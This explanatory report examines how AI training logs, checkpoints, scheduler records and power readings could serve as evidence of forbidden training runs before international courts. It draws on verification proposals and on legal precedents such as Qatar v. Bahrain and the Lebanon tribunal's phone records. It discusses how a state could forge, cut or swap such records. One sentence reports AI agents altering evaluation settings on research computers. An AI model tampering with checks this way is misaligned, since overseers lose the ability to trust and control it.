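# Training logs, checkpoints and cluster records as evidence before international tribunals

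## What training records are and what a tribunal would ask of them

Training a large AI model means running a program on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Throughout the run, the program logs its own progress, and the computing centre records which chips each job used, how hot they ran, and how much electricity the site drew. Engineers keep these records to find faults and to restart a run after a crash. If states ever agreed to forbid some kinds of training, the same records would become evidence. A state accused of a forbidden run would presumably deny it, and an international tribunal would have to decide how far to trust files that came mostly from that state's own machines.

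States that want such an agreement have a reason to work this out beforehand. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that whether AI agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. They compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither will sign an agreement and hold back if the other could cheat undetected. A credible way to check compliance changes that choice. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible partly because negotiators had new ways to verify missiles.

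Satellites and spies can reveal the broad features of a country's computing, such as its spending on chips and power plants, without help from the state under suspicion. They reveal much less about what the chips compute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Checking what the chips were used for therefore requires cooperation from the operator, the company or state body that runs the machines. The operator gives an account of what it did, and a verifier, such as an inspectorate or a tribunal's expert, tests that account against the records.

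### The records that one run leaves

In a hypothetical run, an operator trains a language model on 10,000 chips for 60 days. Before the run starts, engineers choose the settings and assemble the text, and the training program shuffles the text into batches. The data order is the list of which pieces of text went into which batch. Many operators never store this list because the program can regenerate it from a single starting number, provided nobody has changed the code or the files.

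Training then repeats one operation. The program measures the loss, which is the model's error on the current batch, works out how each of the model's weights should move to lower it, and moves them. In its simplest form:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, g(\theta_t, B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $g$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. A large run takes thousands or millions of steps. Every step or every few steps, the program adds a line to the training log with the loss, the learning rate, the speed and any errors. On a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first, then slowly, with bumps where a chip failed or a batch was unusual.

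The program also periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer's state (the running averages that training methods carry over from earlier steps). For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes up two terabytes before the optimizer's state is counted, so operators often delete most of the copies once a run is over. Because this deletion is routine, a gap in the series of checkpoints proves little by itself.

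The data order, the settings and the sequence of checkpoints make up the training transcript. They belong together because anyone who has one checkpoint, the settings and the batches that followed can use the formula to compute, to a close approximation, what the next checkpoint should have been.

The computing centre keeps its own records. Its scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, logs who requested chips, how many they requested, and when each job began and ended. The invented run would appear there as 14.4 million chip-hours. Sensors on the chips produce telemetry, which includes readings of temperature, load, power draw and memory errors. The electricity meter records energy use, which would be about 20 gigawatt-hours for this run if each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts.

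| Record | Who makes it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | The operator's engineers, through the training program | Anyone who can write to the project's files |
| Training log | The training program | The same people, with a text editor, unless another company hosts a live copy |
| Checkpoints | The training program | The same people can delete or swap files; a convincing substitute takes real computation |
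| Scheduler entries | Software that the centre's administrators run | The administrators, who may work for a cloud company |
| Chip telemetry | Sensors and firmware (built-in software) on the chips | The administrators, once readings reach their database; the manufacturer or a skilled attacker, inside the firmware |
| Electricity readings | The power company, and often the site's own meters | The power company's staff; the operator, for its own meters |

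The bottom rows are much less reassuring in a dispute between states than in a commercial lawsuit, where a power company has little reason to lie for a customer. The accused government may own the power company and may be able to give orders to the cloud provider. Shavit plans for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that may gain by breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party has a strong reason to doctor the records convincingly. AI agents with access to a cluster may also change its files. OpenAI says its agents did this in July 2026, when they altered evaluation settings on its research computers.

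The records a tribunal needs depend on the rule. Shavit lists properties that a verifier could establish by monitoring training: the total computation, the content of the data (such as whether it includes code for breaking into computers), settings such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the finished model's scores on tests of ability. If the rule bans runs above a certain size, scheduler records, telemetry and meter readings provide most of the proof. They provide almost no evidence of whether a developer broke a ban on training with attack code, because meter readings are much the same whatever text the model is trained on, so judges would need the training data and a record of the order in which it was used.

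### Four doubts about a record

Suppose the treaty capped runs of this size at 30 days, and the operator ran for 60. It could later cut the second half of the training log and change the end date in the scheduler's database. A plain text file keeps no trace of its earlier contents, so the cut would show only if someone else had kept a copy of the log or its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

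The operator could also fabricate a record after the fact. This is easy to do with a log, since a few lines of code can produce a falling loss curve with plausible noise. Checkpoints are much harder to fabricate because a verifier can load their weights and see whether the model works.

An operator could also deceive a tribunal without forging anything. If the same cluster trained a permitted model in the spring and a forbidden one in the summer, the operator could present the spring files as the summer's. An expert who searched them for edits would find none. Only evidence tying the files to particular machines in particular weeks would expose the switch. Shavit's design tries to provide that evidence. The chips' firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to that snapshot. The verifier would also check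 that no other valid transcript could have led there. Shavit conceded in 2023 that many of the chips already sold lacked the security features this requires.

Lastly, the files may all be genuine and correctly labelled but omit the forbidden run. Experts cannot rule this out from the files alone. They need an independent count of what should exist, in chips, hours or kilowatt-hours. For this reason, Shavit's scheme includes tracking chips through the supply chain, so that no owner can understate its total. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread one run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make the count harder because a verifier would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

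An accused state can raise these doubts too. Training records might reach a tribunal through a defector, a hacked server or an intelligence service, and the state could answer that its accuser had altered them, invented them, or left out files that explained the incriminating ones. So a method for checking the records must let an innocent operator clear itself as well as work against a guilty one.

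### Who would judge, and the terms they would use

Three kinds of body might hear such a case. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, decides disputes only between states, and only if both sides have consented through a treaty clause, a general declaration or a special agreement to bring that one case. An arbitral tribunal is a panel, commonly of three or five members, set up for a single dispute under rules that the parties largely choose. The parties could write rules of evidence for training records or appoint members who understand them. A treaty body is a standing institution that oversees one agreement. Shavit's model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states are keeping their nuclear commitments.

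For training records, the choice matters mainly because of timing. A treaty body with inspectors could require operators to keep logs in a fixed form from the first day of a run, and could visit while the chips were still working. A court or arbitral panel normally comes in after the dispute has begun, and has to take the records as it finds them.

Lawyers distinguish four questions that people confuse in everyday speech. Admissibility is whether the tribunal may consider a record. Authenticity is whether the record is what the party producing it says it is. Reliability is whether anyone should believe the contents of an authentic record. Weight is how much the record counts alongside all the other evidence.

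A tribunal may consider a training log's admissibility, authenticity, reliability and weight, and the same log can do well on one and badly on another. If the accusing state stole the log from a server, the judges may first have to decide whether to admit it, though international courts seldom exclude evidence. The log is authentic if it is the file that the program wrote during the run in question. It may still be unreliable even if no one was dishonest. For example, a program that crashes and restarts from an old checkpoint can log the same stretch of training twice, making the run look longer than it was. A log that is both authentic and accurate may carry almost no weight if the treaty restricts the training data and the log contains only losses and speeds.

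Doubts about altered and invented records concern authenticity. So does the doubt about the spring log that the operator presents as the summer's, even though every byte of it is original. If a computer expert reports that nobody has altered that file, a judge could easily take this to mean that it is authentic, and both could miss that it belongs to another run. When the operator withholds records, the files it does hand over may still be authentic and reliable. The omission reduces only their weight as proof that nothing else happened.

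### Whether any AI agreement gives a tribunal this task

No AI agreement in force in early December 2026 assigns an international tribunal to judge training records. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. It is not in force, and it would not fill this gap if it were. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret training run would probably fall under one of these exceptions. Under Article 29, the parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, which could include a court, but the article does not name one or require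 anyone to appear before one.

The convention is not in force either. Five parties must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and it then takes effect after a wait that in most cases exceeds three months. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council.

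Two newer initiatives do not fill the gap. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), governments including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan founded an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai in July 2026. Its declared aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". By November it had 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry, as reported by Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The ministry said the organization was still being prepared and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. These announced purposes do not include policing training runs. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, does call for urgent results on verification,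 but it is a diplomatic statement that names no tribunal, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

Even without an AI treaty, two states might agree to arbitrate a dispute, or one might claim that a training run broke an older obligation. A tribunal hearing such a case would have no special rules for training records. Proposals for a proper regime are appearing. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI development can be verified and independently audited. Harack and colleagues were more cautious about timing, judging in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort, partly by installing special verification hardware. Work on evidence about training was still at an early stage in May 2026, when more than 100 researchers and engineers met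 at a workshop on AI verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports considerable attention to proving which version of a finished model is running, and lists evidence about training itself as a direction for future research.

### Five answers, and what divides them

The most conservative way to judge whether training records are believable is to weigh them like any other document, by asking who made them, for what purpose and what other evidence supports them. Under a stricter approach, trained people would copy the files under fixed rules and keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. But the chain of custody begins only when the files are collected, and the operator may have rewritten them before then.

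Sealing is meant to close that interval. During the run, the operator gives an outsider a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes a record without revealing it. The operator can still seal a false record, so a fourth answer is to rerun short stretches of the training from one checkpoint and see whether they lead to the next checkpoint. The last answer is to trust only instruments outside the operator's control, such as independent power sensors. *AViD Workshop 2026* lends this some support, stating that assurances generated by the hardware inside a data centre are likely to be insufficient on their own against a state that controls the data centre.

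Which answer looks best depends heavily on whether experts can expose forged machine records. If they usually can, ordinary judging may be enough, and much of the expensive machinery is unnecessary. It also depends on whether anyone can show that a training run is missing from otherwise honest files, and on whether a tribunal can test records fairly when the operator insists on keeping them secret. Even judges who trusted the records would have to decide how sure they must be before finding that a state broke its commitment.

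## The case for letting judges weigh training records like any other document

An international court could handle a training log under its existing rules, few of which exclude evidence. In a dispute between states, each side files what it wishes, the other side's experts challenge it, and the judges decide how much weight to give it. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, also has few rules that exclude evidence. Its statute does not distinguish between a witness statement, a phone video and a database export.

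There is a good case for letting judges weigh training records as they weigh other documents, since they have always had to deal with forged letters and coached witnesses. A fixed list of technical conditions would exclude genuine records over small faults, such as a missing signature on a custody form, and a careful forger might still meet every condition. Judges who are free to weigh a record can ask who would have gained by changing it and what other evidence should exist if it is genuine.

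### The criteria in *Armed Activities*

The International Court of Justice (2005) explained how it weighs documents in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a case in which the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invading it in August 1998. Both governments had filed many UN reports, letters, maps, interviews and press cuttings. The court said it would be cautious about material prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. It preferred evidence that dated from the time of the events and came from people with direct knowledge. It would pay particular attention when people acknowledged facts that hurt their own state, and would give weight to evidence whose accuracy no impartial person had challenged, even before the litigation. It also valued testimony that experienced judges had tested by cross-examination, which in this case it found in the report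 of the Porter Commission, a Ugandan judicial inquiry that both states accepted as credible.

The court applied these criteria to particular facts. The DRC claimed that Ugandan soldiers had joined an airborne attack on the Kitona base on 4 August 1998. Its evidence was an interview with an airline pilot, conducted more than three years later by a legal adviser in a Congolese military security service. Uganda produced a sworn statement from its army's chief of staff, prepared for the case in November 2002. The court distrusted both and was more persuaded by papers from August and September 1998, in which the DRC itself had told the United Nations that the troops at Kitona were Rwandan. It declined to find that Uganda had taken part. The court dated the capture of Beni, a town in the east, to 7 August, relying on what Brigadier General Kazini, who had commanded Uganda's forces in the DRC, had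 told the Porter Commission.

The same reasoning applies fairly easily to a training run. Suppose again that a treaty caps large runs at 30 days and that the accused state says its run stopped on day 30. A report that its engineers write for the hearing resembles the chief of staff's sworn statement. An automatic scheduler entry from day 45, made while the job was still running, is more like the letters of 1998. Entries in the state's own database that put it in breach are close to Kazini's testimony, because the operator had no motive to invent them. The parallel is loose, since the court was thinking of people who concede a point and a scheduler entry is not a concession, but the reason for believing the evidence is the same.

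Training records have more trouble meeting other parts of the test. If one operator runs all the machines, the training log, the scheduler's database and the chip telemetry come from a single source, even though they look like three pieces of evidence. Their dates are also hard to verify. The judges could be confident that the DRC had blamed Rwanda at the time because one of its letters went to the President of the Security Council on 2 September 1998. Unless an outsider received a copy, a training log carries only the date that the operator's own computer gave it.

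### Eighty-two documents that left a case

When judges weigh documents freely, they rely on the opposing state to find the flaws. Bahrain did this on a large scale in *Qatar v. Bahrain*, a dispute over the Hawar Islands, the coastal district of Zubarah and the sea boundary between the two countries. Qatar's main written argument in 1996 drew on 81 old letters, maps and other papers that apparently nobody outside Qatar had seen before. In September 1997, Bahrain wrote to the court's president that all 81 were forgeries (State of Bahrain, 1997).

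Bahrain's 12 experts had mostly asked simple historical questions. Five of the letters were to or from people who were dead on the date written at the top. The supposed author of a letter dated 1937 had been ten years old that year, was still alive, and denied writing it. Twelve documents were to or from a "Vali of Hasa", a governor's post that the Ottoman Empire never had. Fourteen papers that Ottoman officials had supposedly written for one another were in Arabic, when they should have been in Ottoman Turkish. Researchers also spent almost nine months searching 12 archives in seven countries for the copies and cross-references that real correspondence leaves behind, and found no trace of any of the documents.

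Bahrain later challenged one more document, and the court ordered Qatar to report on the authenticity of all 82. The State of Qatar's *Interim Report on the Question of the Authenticity of the 82 Documents* (1998) gives little reason to hope that forensic science will settle such questions. Qatar had earlier sent a sample of its collection to a German expert, who found nothing suspicious about the age of the paper and ink. After the challenge, Qatar hired two pairs of examiners. One pair studied 75 originals and declared that all were authentic and that 57 different people had written them. The other pair studied 79 documents, including some photocopies, and found faults in 77. They agreed that the paper was old, but thought that some of it came from old books and files.

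Faced with experts who contradicted each other, Qatar announced that it would disregard all 82 documents, without admitting that any was forged. In February 1999 the court recorded that decision and ruled that the next round of written arguments would not rely on the documents. The International Court of Justice's final judgment, *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (2001), recounts the letters and orders but makes no finding about who made the documents or whether they were false. In *Separate opinion of Judge Fortier* (2001), Fortier, whom Bahrain had chosen to sit in the case, objected that the documents had "polluted" and "infected" the whole of Qatar's argument and that the court had a duty to do more than narrate what had happened.

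This episode is probably the best evidence for the free-weighing view. No rule of admissibility kept the documents out. An opponent with a strong motive examined them closely, and within about 17 months of the first complaint the documents had dropped out of the case. Qatar had to argue for the islands on other grounds, and the court awarded them to Bahrain.

But Bahrain's success depended on evidence that Qatar did not control. A real letter from an Ottoman governor should have left traces in Istanbul, and one from a British official in London. A training run leaves far fewer traces outside the operator's buildings. The German expert's clean result also shows the limits of testing the document itself, because old paper passes a test of its age whatever someone writes on it later. Checking that a log file has the right format and plausible timestamps has the same weakness, since a forger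 can produce the file with the right software on the right machine. Because Qatar withdrew the documents, the judges never had to say how much proof of forgery they would have required.

### The Lebanon tribunal's phone records

Phone records are a closer precedent for training records than letters are. They were central to the prosecution's case at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN Security Council created to try those accused of the bombing that killed Lebanon's former prime minister, Rafik Hariri, and 21 others in Beirut on 14 February 2005. According to the tribunal's appeals judges (Special Tribunal for Lebanon, 2015), the records covered every mobile call and text message in the country from 2003 to 2010. Each record gave the two numbers, the time and length of the call, the handset's identity, and the cell sectors (the areas that particular antennas served) at the start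 and end of the call, but nothing that anyone had said. The phone companies had made these records to bill and manage their customers.

According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, part of a digest of international rulings on digital evidence, the raw files ran to billions of entries in long strings of numbers and symbols, and the trial judges declined to admit them in that form. Spartak Mkrtchyan, who managed the prosecution's database, loaded the files into it and wrote the procedures for searching them. Analysts then extracted call sequence tables. Each table listed one phone's calls over one period in order, with the other number, the time, the handset and the cell sectors. Because the judges saw these tables, they had to be satisfied that the companies' records were sound and that the analysts had not corrupted them in producing the tables.

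Defence lawyers opposed the tables on several grounds, one of which reached the appeals judges in 2015. Counsel for Hussein Oneissi, one of the accused, argued that investigators should have obtained a judge's permission before collecting a whole country's phone records. The appeals judges, with one dissenting from the entire decision, rejected this argument and held that the transfer of the records had a basis in law and was necessary and proportionate. They ruled only on whether the transfer was lawful, not on whether to admit the tables. The trial judges had postponed that second question until the prosecution called at least one witness to explain how the records were collected, stored and retrieved, and how the analysts had made the tables.

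An analyst who had worked on the tables testified in July 2015, and witnesses on the database followed in September. Peter Sommer, a specialist in digital evidence, had audited the prosecution's database by asking what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and how to test afterwards that nothing had gone wrong. Sommer found the system very thorough. Every entry had a unique number that led back to the company's original file, and a serious loading error would have been obvious at once. The phone records could also be checked against each other. When a customer of Alfa, one of the two mobile companies, called a customer of the other, MTC, each company recorded the call, and the two records matched. But under cross-examination, Sommer agreed that the audit's checks for errors would not reveal manipulation by the phone companies themselves. Sommer also had not reviewed the disks on which the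 companies delivered their data.

Differences between clocks complicated the cross-check. Elvis Stana, a prosecution analyst, testified that Lebanon's switching centres, the machines that route and record calls, had no common clock. The two records of one call might differ by a few seconds, and one centre was out by about 75 seconds. The prosecution used Stana's measurements to match the two records of each call, and looked to the phone companies to explain the large gaps. Defence lawyers also found places where the prosecution's courtroom display did not match the call sequence tables. Bastiaan van der Laken, who worked on the display software, answered that someone always had to check the underlying records by hand before showing anything to the judges.

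The judges went on to admit the tables, and over time they required fewer formalities. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision Admitting into Evidence Revised Exhibit 5D171 Marked for Identification* (2018) accepted a defence table of 63 calls without testimony from the person who had made it. The prosecution wanted to question that person about method and qualifications. The judges thought a memorandum describing the method was enough, because the prosecution could check the table against the raw records and had not identified any errors in the revised version.

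The trial judgment came in August 2020, after 13 years of work (Traldi, 2020, *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Hands Down Historic Verdict on Hariri Assassination Charges*). The American Society of International Law puts the evidence at 297 witnesses and 3,135 exhibits. The judges convicted Salim Ayyash and acquitted the other three. Call records can show that a set of phones worked as a closed network, but they cannot show who was using each phone. Investigators had tried to identify the users partly by mapping the homes of the accused, to help establish which phones were theirs, but this was not enough to convict the three acquitted men. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, the judges called the phone data "completely circumstantial" and "too remote". In March 2022 the tribunal's appeals judges reversed two of those acquittals and convicted Oneissi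 and Hassan Merhi. The two panels of judges disagreed about what the phone records proved, although nobody had shown the records to be false.

### The same steps with a scheduler log

A scheduler log is the training record most like a phone company's files. Software writes it automatically, in the normal course of business, to allocate chips and often to bill for them. Most of what happened in the Lebanon case has a counterpart with scheduler logs.

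| In the Lebanon case | With a scheduler log | Where the parallel strains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw call records, made for billing | The scheduler's database, with an entry for each job | The centre's administrators can edit it |
| A call sequence table for one phone | A table of every job on one cluster, in time order | The analyst must decide which jobs belong to one run |
| Witnesses on how the records were made, stored and retrieved | Administrators who explain the same things | They may work for the accused state |
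| Two companies' records of the same call | A cloud company's invoice, or a power company's meter readings | One government may control all of them |
| Clocks up to 75 seconds apart | Clocks in the scheduler, the chip sensors and the meter | Small errors matter only for matching brief events |
| Linking a phone to a person | Linking a job to a model | A job's name is whatever the user typed |

Grouping the jobs would be harder to justify than it appears. Large runs crash, and each restart may create a new job with a new number. The invented run of 60 days on 10,000 chips might therefore appear in the scheduler as 40 jobs, none longer than a few days. The operator could say that these were 40 separate experiments, each well under the 30-day limit. An analyst who merged them into one line would be making the central accusation, even if the merger looked like tidying up data. To justify the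 merger, the accuser would need other evidence, such as a training log whose step numbers continue across the restarts or a checkpoint that one job saved and the next one loaded.

Clock errors, by contrast, should rarely matter much. An error of 75 seconds in a run of 60 days is about 0.0014 per cent. It would matter only if an expert wanted to match a brief dip in the site's power to a particular crash, and the expert could then measure the offset first, as Stana did. Judges have also dealt sensibly with records that disagree for innocent reasons. In 2021 a judge at the UN body that finishes the work of the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals heard that some recorded calls differed in length from the entries in the phone data. The Leiden Guidelines note that the judge accepted expert evidence that manipulation was an unlikely cause and that the two systems might have measured calls differently.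 Similarly, a scheduler that counts from when it reserves the chips will report a longer run than a training program that counts from its first step.

The Lebanon experience is most discouraging on linking a job to a model. Under a ban on training with attack code, a scheduler entry is like a record that one phone called another. It shows that a job ran, for how long and on which machines, but not what the job did.

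### A presumption of reliability, and the judges who would apply it

The ICC went further in July 2025, when it convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic in a case with roughly 104 items of phone data. Irving and Rewald report in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* that the judges thought call records could "generally be presumed reliable". The judges reasoned that automated systems produce the records in the ordinary course of business, that people with the right expertise oversee the process, that nobody can alter the records in their raw form, and that a phone network benefits from keeping them accurate. An opponent can defeat the presumption only with specific examples of irregularities in how the data was collected, stored, formatted or transmitted.

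A lawyer arguing for free weighing would want the same presumption for scheduler logs. The first part of the reasoning fits, since schedulers are automatic and competent people run them, but the rest fits much less well. An administrator with the right password can change a scheduler's database. A phone network that miscounts calls loses money or customers, whereas an operator under a treaty limit may have a great deal to gain from miscounting chip-hours. The presumption would also be hard to rebut. To point to a specific irregularity, the accusing state would need the raw database and time with the people who maintain it, and the accused state controls access to both.

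The presumption is also narrower than it sounds. The same judges gave call records low probative value on their own, because the records could not show whose phone it was or that two particular people had spoken. They also treated questions about who created a call record, and by what process, as matters of reliability rather than authenticity, which could confuse an expert witness. On that approach, a dispute over whether the scheduler or a person made a certain entry might count as one about reliability, although a computer expert would naturally call it one about authenticity.

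ICC judges seem comfortable with this general approach. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026), in *New evidence, new challenges*, interviewed 11 sitting judges and one recently retired judge from the court, which normally has 18. They asked about videos, photographs and other material from personal devices, and about the risk of AI fakes. Most of the judges saw fakery as a familiar problem in a new form, which lawyers and experts could expose in the usual way. One described the test as "It's not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt". Only one of the 12 wanted new rules on admissibility.

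The judges disagreed about who should have to prove that a contested item is real. One thought the party relying on it should. Another worried about the time this would take and would ask for proof only where there was real doubt. McDermott and colleagues also point to Ukraine and the Netherlands' case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, in which the court rejected a vague claim of forgery. Russia had objected to a photograph that existed in two versions. In 2022 the court accepted an explanation for the two versions and held that signs of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the picture.

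The interviews are weaker support for trusting machine logs. Several judges relied on lawyers not to submit evidence they know to be false, but a state's lawyers at The Hague may not know whether an administrator at home altered a database. One judge said that the first thing to ask about a recording is who made it and whether that person has an obvious bias. A log from a government's own cluster was made by that government, which has an obvious interest in the outcome of the case.

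### When the record-keeper is the accused

Sommer admitted that the audit would not have caught manipulation by the phone companies, Alfa and MTC. This did little damage to the prosecution because none of the men on trial for Hariri's murder ran either company. The same admission could ruin a case about a training run, because the operator may be the accused state itself.

How much weight a training record deserves depends heavily on who owns the cluster. If the run used chips rented from a private cloud company in a third country, the phone precedents apply well. The company would have billed for every chip-hour before any dispute began, it would have a business reason to keep the numbers accurate, and its staff could testify without fear of the accused government. If the run took place in a defence ministry's data centre, the same scheduler might produce an identical file, but the people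 keeping that file would take orders from one of the parties. Sports arbitrators faced this problem with the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's database, because the side under suspicion held the originals.

Defenders of free weighing can reply that an operator hiding days 31 to 60 would have to change the training log, the scheduler's database, the telemetry, the storage records and the electricity readings, and make them all agree. Any slip could expose the whole set, much as a dead man's letter exposed part of Qatar's. Dozens of engineers would know the truth, and one of them might talk. Judges would also notice if a state that runs its data centres carefully claimed to have lost exactly the files that mattered. This argument is good against a clumsy or hurried forger, but weaker against a government that planned the deception before the run started and had months to prepare, especially since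 Bahrain's experts had 12 archives to search and a verifier here might have only an invoice and a meter.

Delay weakens the approach further. The trial judgment on the Beirut bombing came fifteen years after the attack. Such a delay may be tolerable for a murder, whose facts do not change, but a state could copy and use a forbidden model many times before a court finished hearing the technical evidence.

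Free weighing is also much better at showing that a state breached its obligations than at showing that it complied. Judges have good reason to believe entries that show a breach, provided they know the entries came from the operator and not from a hostile intelligence service. Entries showing compliance are weak evidence, because a state that had cheated would produce them too. Suppose a government stopped its run on day 30 and hands over a log that ends there. A government that ran on to day 60 and deleted the later entries could hand over the same log. If neither had outside evidence, the criteria in *Armed Activities* would give the judges no reason to treat them differently.

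## The case for strict rules on collection and custody: the Berkeley Protocol

Judges who weigh evidence freely have to assess what may have happened to a file before it reached them, often with little information. In the Lebanon case, the specialist who audited the prosecution's database had not reviewed the disks on which the phone companies delivered their call records. Many forensic specialists would say that someone should have closed this gap at the start. In their view, the credibility of digital evidence depends on how people handle it. Trained staff should copy the file by a fixed method and record each step as they take it, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work and get the same result. A court, or an accused state that suspects the inspectors of swapping a file, can then test whether anyone changed the file after collection without having to guess at motives.

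### A manual for evidence from the internet

The fullest set of such rules for international cases is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. The project grew out of a meeting the Center held in 2009 and took more than 150 consultations. Human rights investigators were relying heavily on videos and photographs from social media, but each organization handled them in its own way. Two older UN manuals served as models, the Minnesota Protocol on suspicious deaths and the Istanbul Protocol on documenting torture. The final edition came out in June 2022. Its rules on handling evidence are in a 15-page chapter, *Investigation Process* (2022).

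The Protocol is professional guidance and does not bind any court. OHCHR made it flexible because its users range from small charities to international prosecutors, and left out particular software because tools change. A court would not automatically exclude evidence from a party that ignored the Protocol, but the other side's lawyers could ask why that party had skipped a step the UN recommends.

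The Berkeley Protocol covers only open source information, which any member of the public can see, buy or request, such as posts, satellite images and published government data. OHCHR contrasts this with closed source information, which investigators get through a court or from an owner who hands it over. A state's training records are closed source, so an inspector who followed the Protocol would be applying rules written for open source information.

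### From search to analysis

The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases. An investigator looking into an air strike on a market would begin with online inquiries, searching in all the relevant languages and recording which search terms led to each item. Before downloading a video, the investigator makes a preliminary assessment of whether it is relevant, whether it looks reliable, whether the platform is likely to remove it, whether the file is safe to open, and what legal duties come with holding it. OHCHR includes this phase partly to discourage investigators from collecting too much, since prosecutors may later have to review and disclose everything collected. The next three phases are collection, preservation and verification. The last phase, investigative analysis, covers work such as mapping incidents, after which the investigator often has to search again.

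OHCHR treats three items as the minimum to collect from a web page that may end up in court: the web address, the source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time. Investigators should also save any embedded videos or pictures, the metadata (information about the file, such as its upload time), and useful context such as comments. They should record who collected the item, the IP address and any false identity the collector used, and the time of collection from a synchronized clock.

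They should also compute a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and anyone who holds the file years later can compute the hash again and compare the two to check whether the file has changed.

Preservation then keeps the item usable. One copy, which OHCHR calls the evidentiary copy, stays untouched, and analysts work on others. The Protocol relays IT experts' advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in another place. Because storage decays, archivists should regularly recompute the hashes of random files. They also have to keep the software and equipment needed to open the files, and enough explanation for users to understand them.

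Verification has three parts. Source analysis examines who made or posted the item. For the market video, an analyst would look for the earliest copy online, read the account's older posts to see whether its owner seems to live in that country, and check for ties to either side in the war. Technical analysis examines the file itself, including its metadata and any signs of editing. Content analysis compares what the video shows with undisputed facts. An analyst might match a minaret to a satellite image to identify the location, estimate the hour from the shadows, and check the weather that day. OHCHR recommends considering all three together, because a video with no metadata and an anonymous uploader can still be convincing if the street, the shadows and the damage all match the known facts.

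### What the ICC already requires, and the call for more

The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022), whose chapter on call records covers the Lebanon case, describe how international criminal courts have treated such evidence. *Using the Leiden Guidelines to Address Key Issues in Digitally Derived Evidence* (Opinio Juris, 2022) says that practice suffered from "an absence of uniformity at best", and the Guidelines were meant to give lawyers something to work from. But they draw on selected cases up to December 2021 and disclaim any attempt to set out best practice. They are much more useful for predicting what judges will accept than for deciding how an inspector should copy a file.

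The International Criminal Court has its own filing rules in the *Unified Technical protocol (“E-court Protocol”) for the provision of evidence*, a version of which was filed in May 2023. Each item needs an identifying number and a set of descriptive fields. One field holds a hash that the parties can use if someone challenges the item's authenticity. Another, headed "Chain of Custody", lists everyone who held the item, in date order. The party that collected an electronic file must preserve the original.

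A large checkpoint would fit badly into this system. The International Criminal Court recommends that video files not exceed 700 megabytes and wants larger ones split. Under the same limit, 810 gigabytes of weights would be split into 1,158 pieces. A party that wants to rely on an electronic file in the courtroom must convert it into page images, a PDF, or standard audio or video, but a checkpoint contains only numbers. Unusual file types must be viewable in a free program or supported by the court's own system. Free programs can open many checkpoints, but a judge would see a very large table of decimals.

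*Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (Quick, July 2026) argues that the court has modernized how it receives evidence much faster than how it authenticates it. Its online portal received 74,803 submissions containing more than 400,000 files between May 2023 and October 2024. Yet the court's statute contains no rule on chain of custody and does not require formal authentication. In the *Al Mahdi* case, about the destruction of shrines in Timbuktu, the judges admitted online material without forensic certification. Quick accepts that result because other evidence strongly supported the material, but thinks it is a poor guide for disputed cases. Al Mahdi had also pleaded guilty, which left little reason to contest the files.

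Quick wants an acquisition log for each item, recording the source device, the time, the tools, the investigator's name and a SHA-256 hash. Investigators should copy through a write blocker, which lets them read a device without changing anything on it. An audit log should record every later access, with entries linked cryptographically so that removing one would be detectable. Quick contends that much of this is possible without amending the statute. Judges already consider probative value, and in Quick's view a file has little if nobody can show that it is unaltered. The accused also has a right to challenge evidence, but can do little with that right if the prosecution cannot produce the log and the hash.

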